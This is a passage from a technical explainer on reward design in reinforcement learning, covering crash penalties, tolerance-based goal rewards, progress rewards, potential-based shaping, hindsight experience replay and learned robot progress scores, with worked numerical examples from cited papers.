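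But too large a crash penalty can stop the agent from trying to reach the goal. Suppose a half-trained agent crashes in half of its attempts, and the penalty for each crash is 5,000. The average penalty for an attempt is then at least 2,500, while standing still at distance 10 for 100 steps gives a total penalty of 1,000. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably competent policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value as the agent improves.

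A collision penalty also gives the agent no incentive to keep a safe distance, because the penalty is the same everywhere outside the obstacle. Raising the robot arm's collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 left its average clearance at about 10 millimetres, and raising it to 10 increased the clearance to 17 millimetres. A penalty that began 80 millimetres from each pillar gave a clearance of 48 millimetres.

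### Crashing, idling and arriving

Knox and colleagues' ranking test can show whether a crash penalty is large enough. A successful drive should have the highest return, the parked car the second highest and the halfway crash the lowest. In a 100-step episode on the line, success has a return of −45 and staying at distance 10 has a return of −1,000. Crashing at distance 5 after five steps has a return of −35 minus the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 965 for the crash to rank last.

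Many published rewards fail this test. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and could calculate returns for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave crashing a higher return than staying parked. Knox illustrates how this happens in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing. Its total is 3, while a parked car gets 0.

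A reward can rank the three outcomes correctly and still accept too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1−p)·G(crash)

If success is worth 10, parking 0 and crashing −50, then p is 5/6. Driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

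None of the nine rewards required an agent to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest allowed 4,666 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for such drivers. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say people should not judge by real-world safety standards. It is hard to excuse the other eight this way, although a low crash penalty may have made training easier.

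Language models can make similar mistakes when they write rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for a grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. The researchers call this "reward flooding" and note that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for picking up the key cannot build up this way, but it can still change which trajectories score best.

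The model's rewards were often useful despite such failures. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without any added reward and in 58.3% with the model's first attempt, although results varied widely between attempts. After the model revised its rewards using the results of short training runs, the success rate rose to 97.6%. The revision process included a rule that flagged a high return combined with a low success rate, but this rule also raised false alarms. In a test on another task, with only three training runs per version, removing the rule increased success from 71% to 100%.

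## Rewarding arrival within a set tolerance

A threshold reward with tolerance ε = 0.5 gives an agent 0.6 units from the goal the same reward as one 10 units away, and an agent exactly at the goal the same reward as one 0.5 units away. The total reward an agent can earn depends on whether the designer checks the distance at the end of the episode, at every step, or only until the agent arrives.

### Success at the end

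If the agent gets 1 for ending within the tolerance and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its probability of success:

expected return = 1·P(d_T ≤ ε) + 0·P(d_T > ε) = P(d_T ≤ ε)

Maximising the probability of ending within ε of the goal is different from minimising the average distance to it. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the agent can either end 0.6 units away for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of hitting the goal exactly and a 60% chance of ending 10 units away. The gamble maximises the probability, since the certain option always falls outside the tolerance, but its average distance is 6 units rather than 0.6.

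| Expected reward | Certain miss at 0.6 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the end, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Final distance | −0.6 | −6 |

The gamble is better than the near miss under the threshold reward but much worse under the final-distance reward. If the designer raises ε to 0.6, the near miss always counts as a success, and the agent should refuse the gamble under both rewards.

A threshold can also make an agent more cautious. Suppose the agent can either end at distance 0.5 for certain, which is within the tolerance, or take a 90% chance of an exact hit and a 10% chance of ending at distance 1, which is outside it. The second option has a lower average distance, 0.1, but the first has a higher success rate, so a threshold reward favors the first. The agent should therefore take risks only when it would otherwise miss.

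*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) counts success only at the last step. The paper points out that this favours safe routes over short but risky ones.

An agent gets no extra reward for stopping at the centre of the tolerance, but aiming there can still help if its movements are imprecise. If the tolerance extends 0.5 either side of the goal on a line, and the agent's final position varies around the point it aims for with a standard deviation of 0.5, aiming for the centre succeeds about 68% of the time and aiming for the edge about 48%. This incentive weakens as the agent becomes more precise.

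Like the final distance, the probability of success doesn't account for effort. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats probability and cost separately. Where the agent can reach the goal safely with at least a required probability, the method minimises cost subject to that requirement. Elsewhere, it prioritises raising the probability.

### A threshold on the total

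A designer can also apply a threshold to a total, for example by counting a drone's flight as a success if its summed distance from a target stays below a limit. The best action then depends on the total so far and the time left.

McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked this out for a simple model of robot soccer. The total is the goal difference, and the final reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. At each of 120 steps, the team chooses one of three plays:

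| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

The balanced play gives the best average goal difference at every step, and a team that always uses it wins 44.2% of games and loses 44.2%. But a team one goal down with one step left has a 25% chance of tying if it plays offensively and a 5% chance if it uses the balanced play. The best policy is to attack when behind near the end and defend when ahead. A team that does this wins about 50% of games, loses 35% and ties 15%.

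McMillen and Veloso found this policy by adding the time left and the current goal difference to the state, and giving a reward only at the end. Standard planning methods then apply, although the computation grows with the square of the game's length. They also generated 5,000 random versions in which the opponents were more likely to score whatever the team did. Maximising the result gave an average result of 0.20, compared with −0.07 for maximising the goal difference. The opponents in this model never adapt, which probably makes the advantage larger than it would be in a real match.

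Once the total is sure to pass the threshold, the agent has no reason to add to it. In *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning* (McMillen, 2006), an agent has 1,000 steps in a grid where some squares are worth ½ per step. If the threshold is 200, the agent can alternate between one of these squares and a square worth nothing, and finish with a little under 250. Staying on the rewarded square would earn nearly twice as much, but both policies count as equally successful.

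### Counting steps within the tolerance

If the agent earns a reward for every step it spends within ε of the goal, and nothing for waiting just outside, it gains by arriving early and staying. Slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents an overshoot.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, show why this reward makes an agent hurry. Let the reward be R₊ for each step inside the tolerance and R₋ for each step outside, with R₊ greater than R₋. Suppose the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the agent spends n steps outside before it arrives and stays. Its return is

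G = R₋·(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) + R₊·(γ^n + γ^(n+1) + …)

The first series adds up to (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) and the second to γ^n/(1 − γ), so

G = R₋/(1−γ) + γ^n·(R₊ − R₋)/(1−γ)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second shrinks as n grows. The agent therefore maximises its return by minimising n, whether the two rewards are 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 1 and −1.

This derivation assumes that an agent can stay at the goal once it arrives. If a fast approach makes it overshoot, the agent has to weigh early arrival against time at the goal. In an undiscounted 100-step episode with a reward of 1 per step within the tolerance and 0 outside it, an agent that takes 10 steps to arrive, stays inside for 5 and never returns earns 5. An agent that spends 40 steps outside and then stays inside earns 60.

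Lin and colleagues also found a sign that agents ignore the centre of the tolerance region. In a task where a robot arm moves its gripper to a target, an agent trained with the standard tolerance of 5 centimetres stopped improving at about that distance. An agent rewarded only for matching the goal exactly kept getting closer. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds, but the result is what one would expect from the reward.

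### Reaching the tolerance as soon as possible

Without discounting, an agent maximises the minimum-time reward of −1 per step by minimising the average number of steps to the goal.

A single reward of 1 on arrival also makes the agent hurry if γ is below 1. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, note that the expected return is then the average of γ^n, where n is again the number of steps before the one that brings the reward. The discounted minimum-time return is

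−(1 + γ + … + γ^n) = −1/(1−γ) + γ·γ^n/(1−γ)

This is a constant plus a positive multiple of γ^n, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way if there is no time limit.

Discounting can change how routes rank when arrival times are uncertain. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 or 21 with equal probability, for an average of 11. Without discounting, the first route ranks higher under the minimum-time reward. At γ = 0.9, a single reward on arrival is worth 0.39 on the first route and 0.56 on average on the second, because arriving early raises the discounted reward more than arriving late lowers it.

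The agent may even accept some risk of never arriving. Suppose a shortcut takes 5 steps but strands the agent 10% of the time, and a safe route takes 15. At γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.59 and the safe route 0.23. At γ = 0.99, the safe route is slightly better, at 0.869 against 0.865. If only success at the end of the episode counts, and the episode is long enough for both routes, the safe route is better at any discount factor.

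Nothing that happens after arrival affects the minimum-time return. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to minimise a discounted measure of arrival time, then tested them in 1,000-step episodes that continued after arrival. A humanoid reached the goal in 100% of episodes but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target succeeded in about 90% of episodes by hitting the cube so hard that it slid past the target.

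A four-legged robot also overshot the goal, but it was able to turn back and spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps there. The incentive to rush therefore did little harm to this stable robot, although it was disastrous for one that had to keep its balance.

The remedy was to count an arrival only after the robot, or the cube, had stayed within the tolerance for k steps in a row. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 steps at the goal. The best k depends on the task. For the cube, k = 4 cut the peak chance of later being outside the tolerance from nearly 100% to about 30%. For the humanoid, k = 8 made hardly any difference, and k = 32 cut the chance to about 43%. The new objective doesn't reward staying beyond k steps, but a humanoid that can stand still for 32 steps has learned much of what it needs to keep standing.

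### What the tolerance decides

The tolerance is part of the definition of the task. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes tasks in which a robot arm has to bring an object within 5 centimetres of its target. In the block-turning task that sets both position and rotation, a robot hand has to get the block within 1 centimetre and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target. An earlier version of one arm task, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, allowed an error of 20 centimetres. That makes the target area 16 times as large, so success rates on the two versions are not comparable.

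Halving the tolerance cuts the target to a quarter of its size in two dimensions and an eighth in three. Vastola and Rajan showed that small targets can slow learning exponentially. A fixed tolerance also becomes relatively stricter in a larger space. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues made a maze four times as large without enlarging the goal, an established method's success rate fell below 30%, while their own method's stayed above 80%. Longer routes also made the maze harder, so the tolerance accounts for only part of the drop.

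If the agent's distance measurements are unreliable, it is usually safer to make the tolerance too small than too large. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated reaching task by changing some rewards at random. The agent still learned when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as more failures earned the reward for success. Too large a tolerance causes the same problem by rewarding the agent for stopping in places that don't count as success.

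Lin and colleagues also calculated the longest delay that a strict tolerance can cause for a fully trained agent. An agent that heads for the exact goal may enter the wider tolerance region later than necessary, but by no more than the time needed to cross that region. If the fastest policy takes 20 steps to enter and crossing takes at most 4, the stricter agent enters within 24. A strict tolerance is more harmful during training, when the agent may never find the goal.

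### Soft edges

To guide an agent that has not yet reached the tolerance, designers can let the reward fall gradually beyond ε. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, describe a function that does this in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. The reward is 1 within the tolerance. The designer chooses a margin m, the value v that the reward should have at a distance m beyond the tolerance, and the shape of the curve. With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, the reward outside the tolerance is

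v^((d−ε)²/m²)

A wide margin gives the agent a signal from farther away but weakens the incentive to finish. With ε = 0.5 and v = 0.1, two margins compare as follows:

| Margin | Gain per step from moving from 10 to 9 | Gain per step from moving from 1.5 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | less than 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.44 |
| 9.5 | 0.058 | 0.025 |

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) describes the same trade-off in controlling the plasma in a fusion device. A loose outer limit makes the reward easier to find but makes precise control harder to learn, because each improvement changes the reward less.

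Some soft rewards have no flat region at all. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a curve that works out as

2/(1 + 19^(d/8))

where d is an error in centimetres. The reward is 1 at zero error, 0.37 at 4 centimetres and 0.1 at 8, so the agent always gains by getting closer. This makes it a graded reward on a fixed scale and no longer a threshold. Episodes also end if the error exceeds 16 centimetres, which deters large errors because the rewards are positive.

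Letting the reward fall gradually outside the tolerance can change which behaviour is best. With a margin of 2, the certain miss at distance 0.6 earns 0.99 and the gamble still earns only 0.4, so the agent should accept the near miss. Partial rewards also add up. Control Suite episodes last 1,000 steps and don't end on arrival. An agent that hovers where the reward is 0.9 therefore collects 900, while one that earns nothing for 150 steps and then stays within the tolerance collects 850.

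The designer can instead grade the reward inside the tolerance. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) does this in training a language model to predict durations, with a reward of

max(0, 1 − (error/ε)^α)

where α is at least 1 and sets the shape of the curve. At α = 1, an error of half the tolerance earns 0.5. Accuracy within the tolerance now pays, while a near miss still earns nothing. The paper prefers rewards between 0 and 1 because the plain negative error has no lower limit, and a few huge errors can destabilise training.

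### Learning from the goals that failed episodes reached

Hindsight experience replay makes threshold rewards easier to learn from without making them graded. OpenAI illustrates the idea with a robot that must slide a puck to a target. Its early shots miss, so it receives −1 on every step and has nothing to learn from. But each shot would have succeeded if the target had been where the puck stopped.

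Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turn this into a training method. The agent receives the goal as an input along with the state, so a single policy can pursue many goals. After each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It stores every step with the original goal and the reward the agent received.
2. It picks one or more goals that the episode did reach, such as the puck's final position.
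3. It stores the same steps again with each new goal, and recomputes the rewards by the same rule, 0 within ε of that goal and −1 outside.
4. It trains the agent on a mixture of original and relabelled steps.

Relabelling works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The training algorithm must be off-policy, or able to learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different goal. As the agent improves, it reaches harder goals, and training on these helps it reach the goals it was originally given.

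Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a string of n bits. The agent flips one bit per step and receives −1 until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so random attempts will almost never match. With relabelling, a deep Q-network solved the task for strings of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it.

In Hindsight Experience Replay, a simulated robot arm was trained to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and failed at all of them without it. With simple distance-based rewards, it failed either way. Relabelling worked best with four or eight new goals, taken from positions the object reached later in the same episode. More than eight made performance worse because too little of the training data then concerned the original goals.

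Ghosh and colleagues train the agent to imitate its own relabelled episodes, without estimating returns. This suits a reward for success at the end, because if actions have predictable results, every episode is a perfect demonstration of how to end where it ended. It does not suit the minimum-time reward. If an agent wanders for 20 steps and ends 4 steps from where it started, its moves show how to be there on step 20, but not how to get there quickly. Hindsight experience replay can handle this case because it estimates returns from the relabelled penalties instead of copying the moves.

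Relabelling goals in hindsight can mislead an agent when outcomes depend on chance. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Relabelling sets the goal to wherever the agent landed, so the action always appears to succeed, even though it is useless for reaching any particular state. They had not seen this problem prevent training in practice.

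A more common difficulty is that early episodes may not reach any useful goals. In one of the harder tasks tested by Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, a robot arm rarely touched the cube it had to move, so the relabelled goal was usually the cube's starting position, which the arm could "reach" by doing nothing.

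## Rewarding progress, and shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

A progress reward pays the agent at each step for the distance it has just covered, d_(t−1) − d_t. Moving from a distance of 10 to 9 earns 1, and moving back loses 1. Although this reward comes at every step, without discounting it adds up to a terminal score:

(d_0 − d_1) + (d_1 − d_2) + … + (d_(T−1) − d_T) = d_0 − d_T

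Every distance except the first and last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The starting distance d_0 is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can affect the total only through the final distance. Trajectories A, B and C earn 9, 10 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as the final-distance reward does.

With discounting, the distances no longer cancel completely. Each d_t lowers the return with weight γ^(t−1) when the agent arrives there and raises it with the smaller weight γ^t on the next step. The total is

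d_0 − γ^(T−1)·d_T − (1−γ)·(d_1 + γ·d_2 + … + γ^(T−2)·d_(T−1))

The last term is an integrated reward multiplied by 1−γ, and it can change the ranking. At γ = 0.9, A earns 8.1 and B earns 6.5, so A now ranks higher because it approaches the goal quickly, even though B finishes exactly on it. At γ = 0.99, B still ranks higher, with 9.6 to A's 8.9. In an endless episode, the final distance drops out, and the progress reward ranks policies exactly as the discounted integrated reward does.

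### Paying for approach but not charging for retreat

The cancellation depends on penalizing the agent for moving away from the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the rest.

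The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward and a step back together give 3 − 2 = 1. An agent with no deadline can repeat this until it has collected far more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip gives −2, the same as without either change.

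The same mistake still causes modern training algorithms to fail. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave a PPO agent a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell, with no penalty when it rose. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 training runs, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this indefinitely gives a discounted total of about 2, which is similar to the return for reaching the goal. When they used the same distance in a form that penalized moving away, agents reached the goal in 97% of final tests on the easier of the two tasks.

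### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general form of extra reward that cannot make circling pay. The designer assigns a number to every state, the potential Φ. It can be any function of the state, such as −d or an inverse distance. On top of the task's own reward, the agent receives at each step

F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

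where γ is the discount factor used in the return. Their theorem states that every optimal policy for the combined reward is also optimal for the original reward, and vice versa.

To see why, write s_t for the state after step t and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γ·Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)·[γ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The γ·Φ(s_1) in the first bracket cancels the −γ·Φ(s_1) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. The last term, γ^T·Φ(s_T), shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and it depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, because the sum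 holds for each trajectory separately.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for every bonus that is not potential-based, there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task. In Klassen's example, a bonus of 1 for each step forward is not potential-based, but it does no harm because a round trip still has a net reward of −1. If steps carried no penalty, the agent could gain reward by going back and forth. A designer therefore needs the potential-based form to be sure that a bonus is safe, unless they know how the environment works and can check.

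Ng and colleagues tried potentials based on distance in a grid world with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and there was no discounting. Each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal could expect to get about 0.8 cells closer per step. They therefore estimated the steps remaining as the distance along the grid divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. This potential sped up learning, and so did one half as large, which was a poor estimate of the true returns.

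In a second test, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag collected rather than with closeness to the goal, since the agent may have to walk away from the goal to reach the next flag. This also sped up learning.

### A reward for standing still

With Φ = −d, the shaping reward is

F = d_(t−1) − γ·d_t = (d_(t−1) − d_t) + (1−γ)·d_t

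The first part is the progress reward. The second exactly offsets the penalty that discounting adds to the progress reward, but it also rewards the agent for standing still. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 10, standing still earns 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 per step, and it earns more at greater distances.

This looks like a flaw, but the totals for an agent that starts at distance 10 are all the same:

| Behaviour | Shaping rewards | Discounted total |
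|---|---|---|
| Stand still forever | 0.1 per step | 10 |
| Walk to the goal and stay | 1.09 on the first step, falling to 1 on the tenth, then 0 | 10 |
| Step back to 11 and stay | −0.89, then 0.11 per step | 10 |

The agent that walks to the goal collects its 10 in shaping reward early, and the one that stands still collects the same 10 slowly. Shaping gives neither an advantage, so the best policy depends only on the task's own reward. If the task gives 1 for reaching the goal, walking there is better.

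The totals are equal only if the return uses the same γ as the shaping reward. If the return is undiscounted, standing still for 200 steps earns 20, while walking to the goal earns 10.45. Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping formula. With Φ = −d, omitting it gives the plain progress reward again, and a discounted return then includes the integrated term.

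### When the episode ends

If the episode stops after T steps, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) doesn't vanish. With Φ = −d it equals −γ^T·d_T, so the designer has unintentionally added a final-distance reward. In a ten-step episode at γ = 0.99, standing still at distance 10 now yields 0.96 from shaping, while walking to the goal still yields 10.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can reverse an agent's choice. An agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent should choose the first state, despite its lack of reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

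The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends. This applies only to that episode, so a state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it. Grześ earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero. That does not work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then affects the total in the same way.

Setting the final potential to zero can reward the agent for failing. If it crashes from a distance of 5, where Φ = −5, the last shaping reward is 0 − (−5) = 5. The shaping rewards still total 10, the same as for reaching the goal, so an optimal agent gains nothing by crashing. But an untrained agent may respond to the reward of 5 long before it learns what it missed by crashing.

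Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this in a grid world with a line of lava between the start and the goal. Halfway along, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents that could see a 7-by-7 area died in 53% of episodes with this potential, 29% with a shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. The optimal policy never enters the lava under any of these rewards, but the theorem does not limit how often an agent dies while learning.

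If the algorithm treats a timeout as a real ending, the potential must be zero at the timeout. If it treats the timeout as an interruption, the potential should keep its usual value, because an accurate estimate of the shaped rewards that would have followed contains −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward of c per step is also potential-based shaping, with Φ = c/(γ−1) in every state. In a task that never ends, this reward does not change the ranking of policies. If the agent can end the episode, the potential left over at the end gives it a reason to hurry or delay.

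### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

The theorem concerns which policies are best once learning is complete. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the theorem does not guarantee anything about how fast an agent learns, and that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what shaping does to Q-learning, a common algorithm. Q-learning keeps a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the Q-value towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

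If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same updates. The first learner's update includes γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) because it receives that amount as a reward. The second learner's update includes the same amount because Φ is already in the Q-values that it compares. Their Q-values in a state s always differ by Φ(s) for every action. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so with these methods the two learners also behave identically.

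Suppose there is no discounting, the task has given no reward yet, and all Q-values start at −d. At distance 10, every action is valued at −10. After a step towards the goal, the agent raises that action's value towards −9, and after a step away, it lowers the value towards −11. The agent thus learns which direction is promising before it has reached the goal. Once it has learned the true returns, the starting guesses no longer matter.

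The best possible guess for Φ(s) is the highest expected return from s. With this choice, the shaped return of an optimal policy is zero from every state, and an agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic goal tasks, an agent whose Q-values start too high finds a goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while one whose Q-values start too low can take exponentially long.

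The equivalence is less exact with neural networks. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate returns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping would leave PPO's updates unchanged if the critic's estimates were already lower by Φ in every state. In practice the critic has to learn this difference, perhaps from a narrow view that doesn't include the goal's location. The usual rescaling of rewards during training also keeps the shaping terms from cancelling exactly.

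### When a correct potential fails to help

Müller and Kudenko found that even a perfect potential can be useless if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. They trained a Q-learning agent in a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal return as the potential, so the shaped reward was always 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned after 100,000 steps. If the values start at 1, even the best action yields less than the agent's estimate, so the agent keeps trying the alternatives. If they start at −1, a poor action can look better than all the untried ones, so the agent repeats it.

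Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except where the episode ends. This changes the individual rewards but not the optimal policy. With Φ = −d and γ = 0.99, adding 20 changes the reward for standing still at distance 10 from 0.1 to −0.1 per step. The final step, from distance 1 to the goal, earns −19 instead of 1. Every episode that ends in a terminal state has its shaping total reduced by 20, and most of the reduction falls on the last step.

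Müller and Kudenko choose the constant so that a step that leaves the potential unchanged doesn't make an action look better or worse. In grid-world tests with a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting Q-values. With a reward of −1 per step, runs with a matching constant either learned very quickly or not at all. The constant needed here makes every episode ending attractive, including a timeout far from the goal, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

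They also tested a deep Q-network on Mountain Car, using the car's speed as the potential. Correcting for the reward of −1 per step gave the best results. The only other setting that solved the task reliably used no correction.

Shifting the potential by a constant doesn't fix every failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents in a grid world with one wall and a 5-by-5 view. With a shortest-path potential, the agent never learned in three of ten runs, although it learned in all ten runs without shaping. In the failed runs, timing out earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal, so the shaping reward for standing still seemed a likely cause. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the researchers don't know why.

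The same shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where the main difficulty was finding the single opening. With a 7-by-7 view, success averaged over all of training was 84% with this potential and 56% without shaping. The straight-line potential also satisfies the theorem but, unlike the shortest-path potential, does not lead the agent through the opening. Its average success was 45%, which was not reliably different, statistically, from no shaping.

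Small steps can also earn a reward with the wrong sign. At γ = 0.99 and Φ = −10, moving 0.05 units away from the goal earns 10 − 0.99 × 10.05 ≈ 0.05, which is positive. If the potential is +10 instead, moving 0.05 units towards the goal earns a negative reward. In both cases the sign is wrong for any change below about 0.1. This matters for robots that act many times a second and move only a little each time. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially, so that the smallest change rewarded with the right sign is the same everywhere.

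### Potentials based on everything the agent has seen

Under an ordinary potential, an agent that retreats loses the shaping reward it earned for advancing, even if retreating is part of the solution. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the whole history of training. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) models learning by including everything the agent has observed so far in the state. A learning algorithm is a policy in this model, since it chooses actions based on that history.

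Their theorem says that an extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm if and only if it is potential-based on these larger states. For an agent learning a single task, they also require that the potential never falls during training and stays below some limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, after which it can give any policy only a negligible advantage.

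They tested the idea with PPO on Mountain Car. The task gave −1 per step for up to 200 steps, and they compared three rewards based on the car's displacement from the bottom of the valley:

- Paying for displacement at every step took the car farther up the slopes early on, but it ended up avoiding the goal in order to keep collecting the reward.
- Using displacement as an ordinary potential kept the optimal policy intact but did not help the agent learn. This may be because the car had to give back its reward every time it rolled down to build up speed.
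- Using a smoothed record of the largest displacement so far as the potential helped the agent reach the goal sooner. Rolling back did not lower it.

The third reward is for discovering how to get higher, and the agent stops receiving it once it has learned how. This reward worked in every respect that mattered here, but Mountain Car is a small problem in which the largest displacement is an unusually good sign of progress.

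Potentials can also change because the designer keeps improving them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that the optimal policy stays the same under such changes, provided the potential is zero at the end of each episode. But Müller and Kudenko note that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because a changing potential doesn't correspond to one set of starting values.

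### Keeping the triangle inequality

Some agents learn to reach many goals with a network that treats the cost of reaching a goal as a distance, so the cost of going from one state to another never exceeds the cost of going through a third. The true optimal costs under a minimum-time reward follow this rule, called the triangle inequality, and building it into the network reduces the data needed. Shaping can break the rule because it subtracts a potential from the returns.

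*Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three states. The potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the shaped cost is 1 from the first state to the second, −1 from the second to the third, and 1 directly from the first to the third. The total cost through the second state is 0, which is less than the direct cost, so a network that obeys the triangle inequality cannot represent these values.

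They prove that the rule survives if the potential is never lower than the optimal return without shaping. For the minimum-time reward, they use

Φ = −(1 − γ^(d/η))/(1−γ)

where η is the distance the agent covers in one step. This is the discounted return for a trip of d/η steps at −1 each. As long as d/η never overestimates the number of steps remaining, the condition holds. At γ = 0.99, a robot hand that is 50 centimetres from its target and moves 5 centimetres per step has a potential of about −9.6.

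This kind of shaping improved learning in several of 12 simulated control tasks and worsened it in none. The experiments used hindsight experience replay, which had failed with simple distance-based rewards in tests by Andrychowicz and colleagues. So at least some distance rewards can work with relabelled goals, although the two sets of experiments differ in more than the reward.

### Learned progress scores for robots

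For tasks such as folding a shirt, no simple distance measures how much remains to be done, so researchers train models to estimate progress from video. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), work on these models has grown rapidly, and they can be used to evaluate a robot's behaviour as well as to reward it.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on more than 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The model compares camera images from several angles and gives each state a progress score between 0 and 1. They argue against using plain increases in this score as the reward. With discounting, these increases add up to a reward for spending time at high progress, the same integrated term that appears when distance is used instead of progress.

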